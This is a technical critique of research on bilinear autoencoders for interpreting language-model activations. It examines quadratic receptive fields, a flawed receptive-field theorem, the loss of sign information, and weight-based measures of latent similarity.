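where each W is a fixed symmetric matrix and most of the z values are zero. The atomic hypothesis adds that each matrix has the form wwᵀ for a single direction w. The composite hypothesis lies between them and allows each matrix to be a fixed mixture of a few such matrices. Dooms and colleagues adopt these hypotheses as working assumptions, which any dictionary method needs, and leave it to experiments to show whether real activations satisfy them.

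They describe the quadratic hypothesis as the simplest nonlinear relaxation of the linear one. That is true of the functions involved, but an activation that is sparse under the linear hypothesis can be much less sparse under the quadratic one. Suppose two linear features are active, so that x = aw₁ + bw₂. Then

xxᵀ = a²w₁w₁ᵀ + b²w₂w₂ᵀ + ab(w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ).

Two features produce three terms, and s active features whose strengths vary independently produce up to s(s + 1)/2, or 528 for 32 features. To cover the extra terms, a dictionary needs matrices for pairs of features, and 8,192 features form more than 33 million pairs.

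Atomic latents cannot represent the cross term at all. Their values are squares, so a reconstruction adds up matrices wwᵀ with positive weights. Take any direction v perpendicular to x. The quadratic form of xxᵀ is zero there, because (x·v)² = 0, while that of the reconstruction is the sum of the terms zᵢ(wᵢ·v)². This sum is zero only if every active wᵢ is also perpendicular to v. Since v could be any direction perpendicular to x, every active wᵢ must be parallel to x. The atomic hypothesis can therefore hold exactly only for activations that are multiples of a single atom. For all others, atomic latents give an approximation at best. Composite latents can include the cross term, because

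w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(w₁ + w₂)ᵀ − ½(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ,

which is a mixture of two atoms with opposite signs.

The trained atomic latents don't quite fit the atomic hypothesis, because each is a product (l·x)(r·x) with separate l and r. Dooms and colleagues note that such a product is a difference of two squares, and so a small composite. Their proofs about squares apply to these latents only to the extent that training has made l and r parallel, and they do not report how close to parallel the two are.

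### The shapes of receptive fields

A linear latent is active when w·x > τ, so it responds to points on one side of a flat boundary, which form a half-space. A squared latent is active when (w·x)² > τ, which means w·x is either above √τ or below −√τ. The points between these two boundaries form a slab centred on the origin, and the latent is active on both sides of it. Dooms and colleagues call the receptive field itself a symmetric slab, but by their formula the latent is inactive inside the slab.

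A linear latent can detect a concept if the sign and size of a projection together distinguish it. A squared latent can detect a concept only if the size alone distinguishes it. The paper calls these conditions linear separability and energy separability.

For a composite latent, the shape depends on the eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ of W, since

xᵀWx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … .

When all nonzero eigenvalues are positive, the boundary is an ellipsoid whose half-axis along vⱼ has length √(τ/λⱼ). For example, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 with a threshold of 4 give an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 2. The latent is active outside the ellipse, and it reaches the threshold closest to the origin along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the output of a rank-2 latent doesn't depend on the other 1,022, so the full boundary is a cylinder with this ellipse as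 its cross-section. When W has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the boundary is a hyperboloid, and the latent is active far out along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Unrestricted latents have the same kinds of boundary, but these can depend on all 1,024 directions.

No latent in these autoencoders can have a paraboloid as its boundary, although both papers also list paraboloids among the possible shapes. Every boundary has the form xᵀWx = τ and is therefore symmetric about the origin, but a paraboloid has no centre of symmetry. The graph of a latent's value over a plane can be a paraboloid, and this graph may be the intended meaning.

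Because its boundary can be curved or two-sided, a quadratic latent can detect some concepts that a single linear latent cannot. Suppose a concept is present at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a plane and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so no single linear latent can detect the concept. The sign of the quadratic form x₁x₂ does separate them, since the form is 1 on the first pair of points and −1 on the second.

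Several linear latents together can detect the same regions. Two with opposite directions are active on the two outer sides of a slab, and eight spread evenly around a plane cover the outside of a circle to within about 8% of its radius. The number of linear latents needed to match a sphere equally well grows exponentially with the dimension, while a quadratic latent is still one matrix with a few more eigenvectors. Quadratic latents are therefore more compact, and this matters most for round shapes that occupy several dimensions.

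### Does a sum of squares mean "and"?

Dooms and colleagues also read the shapes as logical operations. They call (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² a conjunction detector for w₁ and w₂, and read (w₁·x)² − (w₂·x)² as "w₁ and not w₂". To check this, let a = w₁·x and b = w₂·x, and suppose a latent counts as active when its value is above 1.

| a | b | a² + b² | ab | a² − b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |
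| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.42 | 1.21 | 0 |
| −1.1 | −1.1 | 2.42 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −1.1 | 2.42 | −1.21 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 25.09 | 1.5 | 24.91 |

The sum of squares is active in the first row, where w₂ is absent, and inactive in the second, where both are moderately present. It measures how much of the activation lies in the plane of w₁ and w₂, so one large projection is enough. No threshold can turn the sum into a true "and" if activations are scaled to length 1, as Dooms and Gauderis do. When w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the sum for such an activation is at most 1, and an activation along w₁ alone already reaches this maximum. A threshold of 1.5 would work if a and b could only be 0 or 1, but activations are continuous.

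The product ab comes closer to "and" because it is zero whenever either projection is zero. For activations of length 1, it is at most ½, and it exceeds 0.4 only if a and b are both above about 0.45 in absolute value. However, it is also positive when both projections are negative, and if the length isn't fixed, a very large projection can make up for a small one, as in the last row.

The difference of squares a² − b², where a and b are the projections onto w₁ and w₂, behaves only roughly like "w₁ and not w₂", because it compares the sizes of the two projections and doesn't require the second to be absent. When a = 3 and b = 1.5, for example, the value is 6.75 even though w₂ is present. The difference also equals (a + b)(a − b), so a latent that computes "and not" for one pair of directions computes "and" for the pair rotated by 45 degrees in the same plane. Whether a latent is labeled "A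 and B" or "A but not B" therefore depends on which directions a researcher treats as concepts.

### What one latent can say about a circle

Quadratic latents are supposed to suit concepts like the days of the week, which form a circle in some models. Dooms and colleagues write that a circle needs one composite latent of rank 2 and a sphere needs one of rank 3, whereas an SAE would need two or three separate latents. Whether this is right depends on what the latent has to do.

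Let x be a point on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, at angle θ, so that x = (cos θ, sin θ). Using the double-angle formulas, we can split its table of products into

xxᵀ = ½I + ½M(θ),

where I is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and M(θ) has rows (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) and (sin 2θ, −cos 2θ). The first part is the same for every point on the circle. The second changes with the point's position, and it turns at twice the speed of the point itself.

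A latent whose matrix is the identity on this plane has the value 1 everywhere on the circle. For an activation elsewhere in the space, it measures the squared length of the part that lies in the plane. A researcher can therefore use it to detect that an activation is about weekdays, but not to identify the day. It can reconstruct only the constant part of xxᵀ, ½I. The squares of the entries of ½I add up to ½, as do those of ½M(θ), so this latent accounts for half of the squared norm of xxᵀ. If points are spread evenly around the circle, no other single latent does better.

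Recovering the rest takes two more latents, with the values cos 2θ and sin 2θ. For points spread evenly over a sphere in r dimensions, one latent accounts for 1/r of the squared norm, and a full reconstruction takes r(r + 1)/2 latents, or six in three dimensions. Two coordinates specify a point on a circle and three specify a point on a sphere, so a quadratic dictionary needs fewer latents than a linear one to detect such a shape but more to describe a position on it.

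Even all three latents together determine the position on the circle only up to a half-turn, because doubling θ and θ + 180° gives the same angle. If the twelve months were evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, January would look the same as July, February the same as August, and so on. Seven evenly spaced days would remain distinct, but their order would change. Monday's nearest neighbours in the product space would be Thursday and Friday, because the point opposite Monday on the original circle lies between them.

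However, circles in real activations need not be centred on the origin. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. The half-turn problem can disappear when the circle is off-centre. Suppose every activation on the circle also has a component of length 1 along a direction m perpendicular to the plane. If w₁ points towards θ = 0, the product (m·x)(w₁·x) equals cos θ, which distinguishes January from July. Computing such products takes further latents that combine m with directions in the plane.

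### The receptive field theorem

Dooms and colleagues also claim that squared latents are inherently more selective than linear ones. Their Theorem 1, the "exponential receptive field gap", takes a unit vector w and an activation x drawn at random from all vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. For any fixed τ between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

P((w·x)² > τ) / P(w·x > τ) = Θ(e^(−dτ(1−τ)/2)).

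The symbol Θ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other as d grows. Dooms and colleagues give the ratio as about 10⁻⁵⁶ at τ = ½ and d = 1,024. From this, they conclude that squared latents have intrinsic activation sparsity and that their receptive fields shrink exponentially faster with dimension than those of linear latents.

The comparison applies the same threshold τ to two different quantities. For a linear latent, w·x > ½ means the activation lies within 60 degrees of w. For a squared latent, (w·x)² > ½ means |w·x| is above 0.71, so the activation must lie within 45 degrees of w or −w. Cones of 45 degrees occupy a far smaller share of a high-dimensional space than cones of 60 degrees, and this accounts for the whole gap. A linear latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be just as selective.

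A fair comparison gives both latents the same cut-off τ for the projection w·x. The linear latent is then active when w·x > τ, and the squared latent is active when (w·x)² > τ², or equivalently |w·x| > τ. Because x and −x are equally likely, the squared latent is active exactly twice as often, in every dimension. For example, with d = 1,024, a linear latent with a threshold of 0.073 is active on about 1% of random activations. The matching squared latent has a threshold of 0.073² ≈ 0.0053 and is active on about 2%.

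The theorem's formula is also wrong for the comparison it does make. The proof relies on √d(w·x) being approximately normally distributed when d is large. This approximation is good for projections of around 1/√d, which is about 0.03 here. But the theorem holds τ fixed while d grows, so it concerns projections many times larger, where the tails of the normal distribution and the true one are very different. For instance, the normal distribution gives some probability to projections above 1, which are impossible for unit vectors.

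The correct value follows from the exact distribution. (This is an independent calculation and doesn't appear in the paper.) The density of t = w·x is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). Integrating it from a cut-off s up to 1 gives, for large d, a probability proportional to

(1 − s²)^((d−1)/2) / s.

The squared latent has the cut-off √τ on two sides, and the linear latent has the cut-off τ on one. Dividing their probabilities, and using (1 − τ)/(1 − τ²) = 1/(1 + τ), gives the ratio

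2√τ (1 + τ)^(−(d−1)/2).

At τ = ½ and d = 1,024 this is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹⁰, or 34 orders of magnitude below the published figure. The decay is exponential, and faster than the theorem states. In three dimensions, where t is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the linear latent is instead active less often at the same τ, on 25% of random activations compared with 29% for the squared latent.

Neither number has much practical meaning. In 1,024 dimensions, a random activation exceeds the linear threshold of ½ with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶, so no dataset would contain an example. A language model's activations are also not random directions. The inputs most likely to activate a latent by mistake are those for related concepts, which the theorem does not cover.

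Squaring does have a smaller effect, which is to increase contrast. If one projection is five times larger than another, its square is 25 times larger. If w·x is normally distributed over a batch of 8,192 tokens, squaring lowers its Hoyer density from about 0.80 to 0.57. But an SAE's ReLU lowers it to 0.56, so on random data a squared latent is about as sparse as a linear latent with a ReLU.

### What the loss of sign merges

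Since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ, no latent in a bilinear autoencoder can distinguish x from −x. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage for features in antipodal superposition, which are stored in exactly opposite directions. They describe such a pair as a single concept stored along ±w, for which an SAE must use two latents even though both directions lie on one line.

They cite Elhage and colleagues for this, but each opposite pair in that work consists of two different features. In one experiment, the toy network had to store two features in a single dimension. It could drop one, or it could assign them the weights 1 and −1, which keeps both but makes it impossible to represent the two at once. A ReLU at the output then separates them by sign. Elhage and colleagues also found that networks trained on features that never occur together tended to place them in opposite directions. If feature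 A gives w·x = 1 and feature B gives w·x = −1, a squared latent has the value 1 for both, so it merges two mutually exclusive features that the network itself can distinguish.

The claim has better support for a single variable that takes both signs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the best way for an SAE to encode one variable when latents cannot be negative. One latent is enough if the variable is rarely active, but if it is active most of the time, the optimal SAE splits it into positive and negative halves, using two latents that point in opposite directions. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, such pairs disappeared once latents could take negative values.

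Even then, the sign usually means something. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that many concepts, such as sentiment, are two-sided. Its SAE keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, with their signs, so one latent can be positive for positive sentiment and negative for negative sentiment. A squared latent on the same direction would show that the sentiment is strong, but not whether it is positive or negative.

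A signed latent can also represent two distinct features that point in opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on pairs whose two features never occurred together. An SAE with signed latents needed one latent per pair, instead of the two an ordinary SAE needed, and the sign showed which feature was present.

An ordinary SAE that has only one latent for such a pair misses one of the features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an SAE in which one latent matched the directions of two known features almost perfectly, except that the sign was reversed for one of them. The latent was active every time the first feature occurred and never when the second did. A squared latent would have responded to both features without distinguishing them, which is sometimes better than missing one.

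How much this matters depends on how common opposite pairs are in real models, and the evidence is mixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing signed latents improved reconstruction by around 30–40% on synthetic data but made it worse on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, an image model. This contradicts earlier results for the same kind of SAE, and the paper suggests that training differences may explain why.

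Quadratic latents can also retain some sign information. Dooms and colleagues write that signed structure becomes inaccessible to the decoder, but xxᵀ loses only the overall sign of x and keeps the sign of each projection relative to the others. Using this to separate features A and B requires all activations to share a component along some direction m. A latent with the value (m·x)(w·x) is then positive for A and negative for B. A bilinear autoencoder can learn this latent because it is a product of two projections, whereas a single square cannot represent it.

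### Adding a constant coordinate

We can supply the shared component directly by appending a 1 to every activation. Write x̃ = (x, 1) for the longer vector, and give the latent a matrix W̃ with one extra row and column, made up of ½f and a corner entry c. Its value is then

x̃ᵀW̃x̃ = xᵀWx + f·x + c.

The linear term f·x distinguishes x from −x. If W is zero, the latent is an ordinary linear one without its ReLU. The new terms also allow a latent to be centred anywhere. For example, the squared distance from a point p is

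‖x − p‖² = xᵀx − 2p·x + ‖p‖²,

which has W = I, f = −2p and c = ‖p‖². Paraboloids become possible too, since x₂ − x₁² = τ is the equation of a parabola. On the circle, a dictionary with linear terms can include the values cos θ and sin θ, so the half-turn problem disappears.

The method would change very little. Each row of L and R would gain one entry, and the kernel formula would stay the same. For d = 1,024, the table of products would grow from 524,800 distinct entries to 525,825. Its last column would be x̃, so the decoder would also produce a direct estimate of x, which a researcher could put back into the language model.

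However, an autoencoder could then reconstruct much of its training target without learning any quadratic structure. If x has length 1, the squared norm of the enlarged table is 4. The products of entries of x contribute 1, the two copies of x contribute 2, and the constant contributes 1. A dictionary with 1,024 latents that copy the entries of x and one latent for the constant would reconstruct three quarters of the squared norm. Appending a number smaller than 1 reduces the problem. With 0.1, the copies of x contribute only 0.02 and the products still contribute 1, but learning linear terms then reduces the training loss only slightly. A researcher would have to choose this number by experiment.

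Dooms and Gauderis suggest bias terms for future work, to restrict latents to known geometries. The 2026 autoencoders still have no linear term, and their learned offset cannot move the centre of a receptive field.

### Quadratic receptive fields in vision research

Neuroscientists had studied quadratic receptive fields long before anyone applied them to language models, and they generally kept the linear term. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, developed tools for functions of the form

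g(x) = ½xᵀHx + f·x + c,

where x is usually a small patch of an image. They too treat such a function as a linear one in an enlarged space, whose coordinates are the entries of x and all their products.

The best-known example is the energy model of complex cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. A complex cell responds to an edge or a pattern of stripes at a certain angle, regardless of exactly where the light and dark stripes fall. The model explains this by squaring and adding the outputs of two filters for striped patterns, offset from each other by a quarter of a cycle. As in the circle example, the position of the stripes corresponds to θ, and the sum of squares stays the same as they move. Moving the stripes by half a cycle swaps light and dark, which turns x into −x. Ignoring the sign is useful in this case because the edge is still there.

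Berkes and Wiskott tested their tools on 50 quadratic functions that they had trained on sequences of natural images to make the output change as slowly as possible over time. In one function, the two largest eigenvalues were almost equal, and their eigenvectors were striped patterns a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the energy model. The eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues were stripes at a right angle to these. The function therefore responds to one orientation and is suppressed by the other, an example of "w₁ and not w₂".

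They compared the sizes of the linear and quadratic terms on 90,000 test inputs, and the quadratic term was larger on average in 46 of the 50 functions. They also pointed out that this result depends on the length of the input, since the quadratic term grows faster, and that neurons in the gerbil's ear have a substantial linear component as well as a quadratic one. In their view, researchers who want to describe how a neuron responds may drop the linear term only after showing that it is close to zero. Neither paper on bilinear autoencoders reports this test for language models. The test would require training an autoencoder with a constant coordinate and measuring how much its latents rely on it.

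## What can be learned from the weights without any input data?

After training, a researcher can compute the matrix W of any latent from L, R and C and study it without running the language model. W is enough to determine exactly, for example, which directions the latent depends on, how large its value can become and how closely W resembles another latent's matrix. Finding out how often the latent is active, and on what text, also requires knowing which activations the model produces.

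### Adding and rotating latents

Suppose two latents seem to belong to one concept, and a researcher wants to study the combination 2z₁ − z₂. Writing out the quadratic forms gives

2z₁ − z₂ = xᵀ(2W₁ − W₂)x.

The combination is another quadratic form, and its matrix is the same combination of the two matrices. Mathematicians call this closure under addition.

Closure also covers rotations, which replace a set of latents with mixtures of those latents. For example, rotating the pair x₁² and x₂² by 45 degrees gives (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2. The first has circles as level curves and the second has hyperbolas, but the new pair contains the same information as the old one.

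SAE latents do not behave this way. Dooms and colleagues write that adding two of them gives another half-space with a new direction, but this is true only before the ReLU is applied.

On inputs of length 1, the values of a quadratic form range from its smallest eigenvalue to its largest. For example, the form with matrix rows (3, 2) and (2, 0) ranges from −1 to 4. Because quadratic forms are closed under addition, a researcher can add up a thousand quadratic latents and find the exact range of the sum from one eigendecomposition. This shortcut doesn't work for a thousand ReLU latents, because the range of their sum depends on which of them can be active together.

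The disadvantage is that ranks also add up. The sum of 32 composite latents, each of rank 32, can use all 1,024 dimensions. Its matrix is still exact, but it no longer identifies a subspace small enough for a person to inspect.

Closure is about adding latents, which is different from adding concepts to an input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested the latter on SAEs in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If latents worked like a list of properties, the latents active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", and some latents for "yellow" should join them. In a toy model with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved this way. Bolik et al. then built 200 sequences of phrases by putting up to five adjectives in front of a noun, and counted how many of the noun's latents became inactive. They report a substantial mismatch between how much the concept changes for a person and how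 much the set of active latents changes.

Quadratic latents could fail the same test. If an activation is the sum of two parts u and v, then

(u + v)ᵀW(u + v) = uᵀWu + vᵀWv + 2uᵀWv,

and the last term can be negative. The latent (x₁ − x₂)² has the value 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but 0 at (1, 1), so it switches off when both parts are present. The advantage of the quadratic form is that we can calculate this interaction from W once we know u and v. Neither paper on bilinear autoencoders includes an experiment like the one with the shovels.

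### Measuring a single latent

Dooms and colleagues publish an interactive viewer with a page for each of 8,192 composite latents. Each page includes three numbers calculated from the eigenvalues λⱼ of the latent's matrix. The table shows the calculation for a latent whose nonzero eigenvalues are 5, −3, 1 and 1. The absolute values of these eigenvalues sum to 10, and their squares sum to 36.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
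|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | (Σ\|λⱼ\|)² / Σλⱼ² | 100/36 ≈ 2.8 |
| Total spectral energy | Σλⱼ² | 36 |
| Share of the top three eigenvectors | (\|λ₁\| + \|λ₂\| + \|λ₃\|) / Σ\|λⱼ\| | 9/10 = 0.9 |

The effective rank is a continuous version of the ordinary rank. It equals r if r eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero, and it falls towards 1 as one eigenvalue comes to dominate. The example latent has rank 4, but two of its nonzero eigenvalues are relatively small, so its effective rank is below 3.

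The total spectral energy is the squared length of W. The viewer labels it "importance" and scales it to average 1 across latents. It measures how strongly a latent amplifies the pattern it detects. If W = sU, where U has length 1, the latent's value is s⟨U, X⟩. The decoder multiplies this value by sU, which adds s²⟨U, X⟩U to the reconstruction, and the factor s² is the energy. A latent with high energy can still contribute little overall if its pattern rarely occurs.

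The share of the top three eigenvectors indicates how much of the latent a three-dimensional plot can show. This share depends heavily on whether it is computed from the eigenvalues' absolute values or their squares. If a latent has one eigenvalue of 10 and ninety of 0.1, the top three account for 54% of the absolute values but 99% of the squares. A low share of the absolute values can therefore come from many tiny eigenvalues that have little effect on the latent's value.

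To find a latent's neighbours, the viewer compares subspaces. Let the columns of Uᵢ be the rᵢ eigenvectors of latent i. The overlap between latents i and j is

‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖² / √(rᵢrⱼ).

If one latent uses the plane of the first and second coordinates and another uses the plane of the first and third, the table UᵢᵀUⱼ contains a single 1 and three zeros, so their overlap is 1/√4 = 0.5. Two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.03.

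This measure ignores the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² span the same plane, so the two forms have an overlap of 1, although the first measures distance from the origin and the second compares two directions. The measure also cannot distinguish between latents of full rank, because their eigenvectors span the whole space and every pair has an overlap of 1.

### Comparing two latents

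The inner product ⟨W₁, W₂⟩ takes the eigenvalues into account. Dividing it by the lengths of both matrices gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. For two squared latents with unit directions w₁ and w₂, it has a simple form:

⟨w₁w₁ᵀ, w₂w₂ᵀ⟩ = (w₁·w₂)².

Directions with a cosine of 0.7 therefore give latents with a similarity of 0.49, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. A similarity of 0.5 indicates closer agreement between two quadratic latents than between two SAE latents.

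When l and r differ, their order can distort the comparison. Swapping them leaves the product (l·x)(r·x) unchanged but turns the matrix lrᵀ into rlᵀ. With l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), both matrices compute x₁x₂, but their inner product is zero. Comparing the matrices' symmetric parts instead solves the problem, because lrᵀ and rlᵀ have the same symmetric part. Dooms and Gauderis define their similarity with lrᵀ itself, so two training runs that learn the same latent with l and r swapped would seem to disagree. How much this matters depends on how close to parallel l and r are after training.

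### Comparing whole dictionaries

A bilinear autoencoder turns the true table X into the reconstruction 𝒲ᵀ𝒲X. If two autoencoders have the same matrix A = 𝒲ᵀ𝒲, they give the same reconstruction for every input, even if no latent in one resembles any latent in the other. Dooms and Gauderis measure this global agreement with

Sim(A, A′) = 2⟨A, A′⟩ / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²),

which is 1 if A and A′ are equal and 0 if the two autoencoders respond to completely unrelated patterns. For d = 1,024, A would have about a trillion entries, but there is no need to build it, because

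⟨A, A′⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨Wᵢ, W′ⱼ⟩².

The pair x₁², x₂² and its rotated version from above show how global similarity differs from a comparison of individual latents. Each of the four inner products between the old latents and the new ones is 1/√2 or −1/√2, so their squares add up to 2. ‖A‖² and ‖A′‖² are also 2, so the global similarity is exactly 1. But each latent's best match in the other dictionary has a similarity of only 0.71.

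In the 2025 experiments, two basic autoencoders that differed only in their random seed had a global similarity of over 99%. Autoencoders with different penalties but comparable sparsity had a similarity of 98%, and the similarity between the densest and sparsest autoencoders was considerably lower.

To compare individual latents, Dooms and Gauderis find the best pairing between the latents of two dictionaries and measure how much of the norm of the table of all inner products lies in the matched pairs. Autoencoders with different sparsity penalties scored 0.5 to 0.6. These scores are better than they sound, because latents within one dictionary overlap, and even a dictionary compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8. Dooms and Gauderis do not report this measure for autoencoders that differ only in their seed.

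Dooms and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with all three kinds of latent. Autoencoders with similar sparsity levels had a global similarity above 90%, but their individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, and by even less between different kinds of autoencoder. They present this as showing how consistent autoencoders are across runs, but the runs used different sparsity penalties. The only result for different seeds is the global similarity reported in 2025.

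The 2026 paper's formula for global similarity also has a problem. It uses the kernel matrix K = 𝒲𝒲ᵀ, whereas the 2025 comparison uses 𝒲ᵀ𝒲. K contains the inner products between a dictionary's own latents, which don't determine what patterns those latents detect. For example, a dictionary with the latents x₁² and x₂² has nothing in common with one whose latents are x₃² and x₄², but both have the identity matrix as K, so the printed formula gives a similarity of 1. Using 𝒲ᵀ𝒲 gives the correct value, 0. K also changes when the same latents are reordered.

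The printed formula for individual latents has a similar fault and also gives 1 in this example. Since the 2026 paper describes the global measure as comparing the subspaces that the latents span, the error seems more likely to be in the notation than in the computation. The paper's public code would show which formula was used to compute the numbers. Until someone checks, the global result from 2025 is safer to rely on.

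### What a high global similarity shows

Two random sets of 16,384 patterns in this product space would have a global similarity of about 3%, so 99% is far above chance. The link to kernel PCA makes this less surprising. Without other constraints, the space that minimizes the reconstruction error is normally unique, so two runs that both come close to the optimum must learn nearly the same space, even if their individual latents differ. Single products and a sparsity penalty add constraints, so this argument isn't exact, but the reconstruction error alone probably explains a large part of the global agreement. The agreement is therefore good evidence that training is reliable, but only weak evidence that the latents are meaningful.

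SAEs probably have global agreement too, since two SAEs that both reconstruct activations accurately produce nearly the same output for the same input. Global agreement is more informative for bilinear autoencoders because they have to discard most of the product space, and two runs could have kept different parts. The 99% for bilinear autoencoders measures global agreement, so it shouldn't be compared with a much lower number for individual SAE latents.

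The best-known measurements of how many individual SAE latents recur across training runs come from Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this measure, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good explanations, so a single run misses features that a person could understand.

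Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Position*. They also paired latents, but took the average cosine over all pairs, which was about 0.80 for SAEs that keep only the k largest latents (TopK SAEs) on Pythia-160M. An average is hard to compare with a share above a threshold, and Song and colleagues had chosen each SAE's settings to maximize its consistency. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU SAEs, while Song and colleagues found more with TopK SAEs.

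We cannot tell from these numbers whether individual bilinear latents are more or less stable than individual SAE latents, because the similarity measures and the amount of training both differ. If every atom in a bilinear dictionary matched its partner with a cosine of 0.7, then under Paulo and Belrose's rule, all of them would count as shared, but the average similarity of the matrices would be 0.49. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increases agreement, and they trained the Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens, hundreds of times more than either bilinear paper used in its main runs.

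### Do similar weights mean similar behaviour?

Dooms and Gauderis argue that comparing bilinear latents is more reliable than comparing SAE latents, because a small change in an SAE's weights can push a latent across its activation threshold. A quadratic latent's weights completely determine its function. If two quadratic latents have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and no eigenvalue of W₁ − W₂ is larger than 0.01 in absolute value, the latents differ by at most 0.01 on any input of length 1.

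That guarantee is useful only when the matrices are nearly equal. At a similarity of 0.5 or 0.8, how alike two latents are in practice depends on the inputs. A simple model makes the dependence explicit. Suppose activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the table of the variances and covariances of their entries. A standard result for the fourth moments of the normal distribution then gives

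Cov(z₁, z₂) = 2 tr(W₁ΣW₂Σ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. (This derivation does not appear in either paper.) If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the right-hand side is a multiple of ⟨W₁, W₂⟩, and the weights alone give the correct correlation, provided that the similarity uses symmetric matrices. Otherwise they can be badly wrong.

For example, the latents x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² have matrices whose inner product is zero. If x₁ has a variance of 9 and x₂ a variance of 1, the formula gives a covariance of 160, and each latent has a variance of 164, so their correlation is 0.98. The latents are almost interchangeable on this data because x₁² is usually much larger than x₂², even though a researcher looking only at the weights would call them unrelated.

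Latents with similar matrices can also be negatively correlated. The matrices of x₁² + 0.3x₂² and x₁² − 0.3x₂² have a cosine similarity of 0.83, but if x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 9, the correlation between the latents is −0.76. In both examples, the standard deviations differ only by a factor of three.

If the activations have a nonzero mean μ, the covariance has another term, 4μᵀW₁ΣW₂μ. Even with this term, the formula is an approximation, because real activations are not normally distributed. Neither paper reports Σ for the models it studies, so we do not know how far the weight-based similarities are from the correlations on real text. The same caveat applies to the global similarity, which gives equal weight to patterns that are common in the data and patterns that never occur.

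A researcher can partly remedy this with little compute by estimating Σ once from a sample of activations and replacing each W with Σ^½WΣ^½. The inner product then agrees with the formula above. For d = 1,024, Σ has 524,800 distinct entries. The comparison would no longer be free of data, but Σ is the only summary of the data it would need.

There is direct evidence that SAE latents with similar weights often behave similarly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. For pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, this similarity explained 87% of the variance in how similar their activity was. Neither paper reports a corresponding test for bilinear latents, which would plot matrix similarity against the correlation between activations on real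 text.

### What still requires data

Dooms and colleagues write that we can compare and decompose quadratic latents "with no forward pass and no data". This applies only after training, because the weights are learned from millions of tokens. Different text or another layer would have produced different latents. The weights also don't show what a latent is about. An eigenvector is a list of 1,024 numbers, and to find out that it relates to years or place names, we have to look at the text on which the latent has large values. For the short labels in the viewer, Dooms and colleagues gave each latent's top examples to Claude, a language model, and did not evaluate the answers.

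How often a latent is active also depends on the data. The eigenvalues determine the range of its values, but not how many activations fall in each part of that range. For example, the viewer computes density from the latent's values on real tokens.

The same is true of manifolds, which are the main reason for using quadratic latents. If the eigenvalues of W are positive, the latent's receptive field has an elliptical boundary, but the activations need not form an ellipse. They could lie in three tight clusters, on a line, or on only one side of the origin with the same W. The eigenvectors narrow the search to a few dimensions out of 1,024, but a researcher still has to plot activations in that subspace to see their shape.

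The autoencoder's weights determine which subspace Dooms and Gauderis plot. They say that their method reveals manifolds purely from these weights, but to see the shapes, they projected the 64,000 most strongly activating of 256,000 inputs onto the subspace. The 2026 viewer samples its points from about 8 million tokens, and a token with twice the overall latent strength is about 16 times as likely to appear. Dooms and colleagues weight the sample this way so that the dense cloud near the origin doesn't hide everything else, but as a result, the number of points in a region doesn't show how common such activations are.

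Choosing the subspace requires no data after training. This is an advantage over Engels and colleagues' search for circles, which had to group SAE latents and then study the reconstructed activations of each group. Anyone with the same weights also gets the same subspace, whichever text they use.

### Does it matter if individual latents are unstable?

Dooms and Gauderis believe that, for bilinear autoencoders, consistency of the whole matters more than consistency of individual latents. They compare this to linear algebra, where people rarely insist on a particular set of axes because their tools work equally well in all of them. Quadratic latents can be rotated and mixed freely, whereas an SAE's ReLU ties it to one set of latents. In the 2026 paper, Dooms and colleagues add that if several decompositions recover the same structure, finding the one that is easiest to interpret matters more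 than finding the true one, as long as it reconstructs well.

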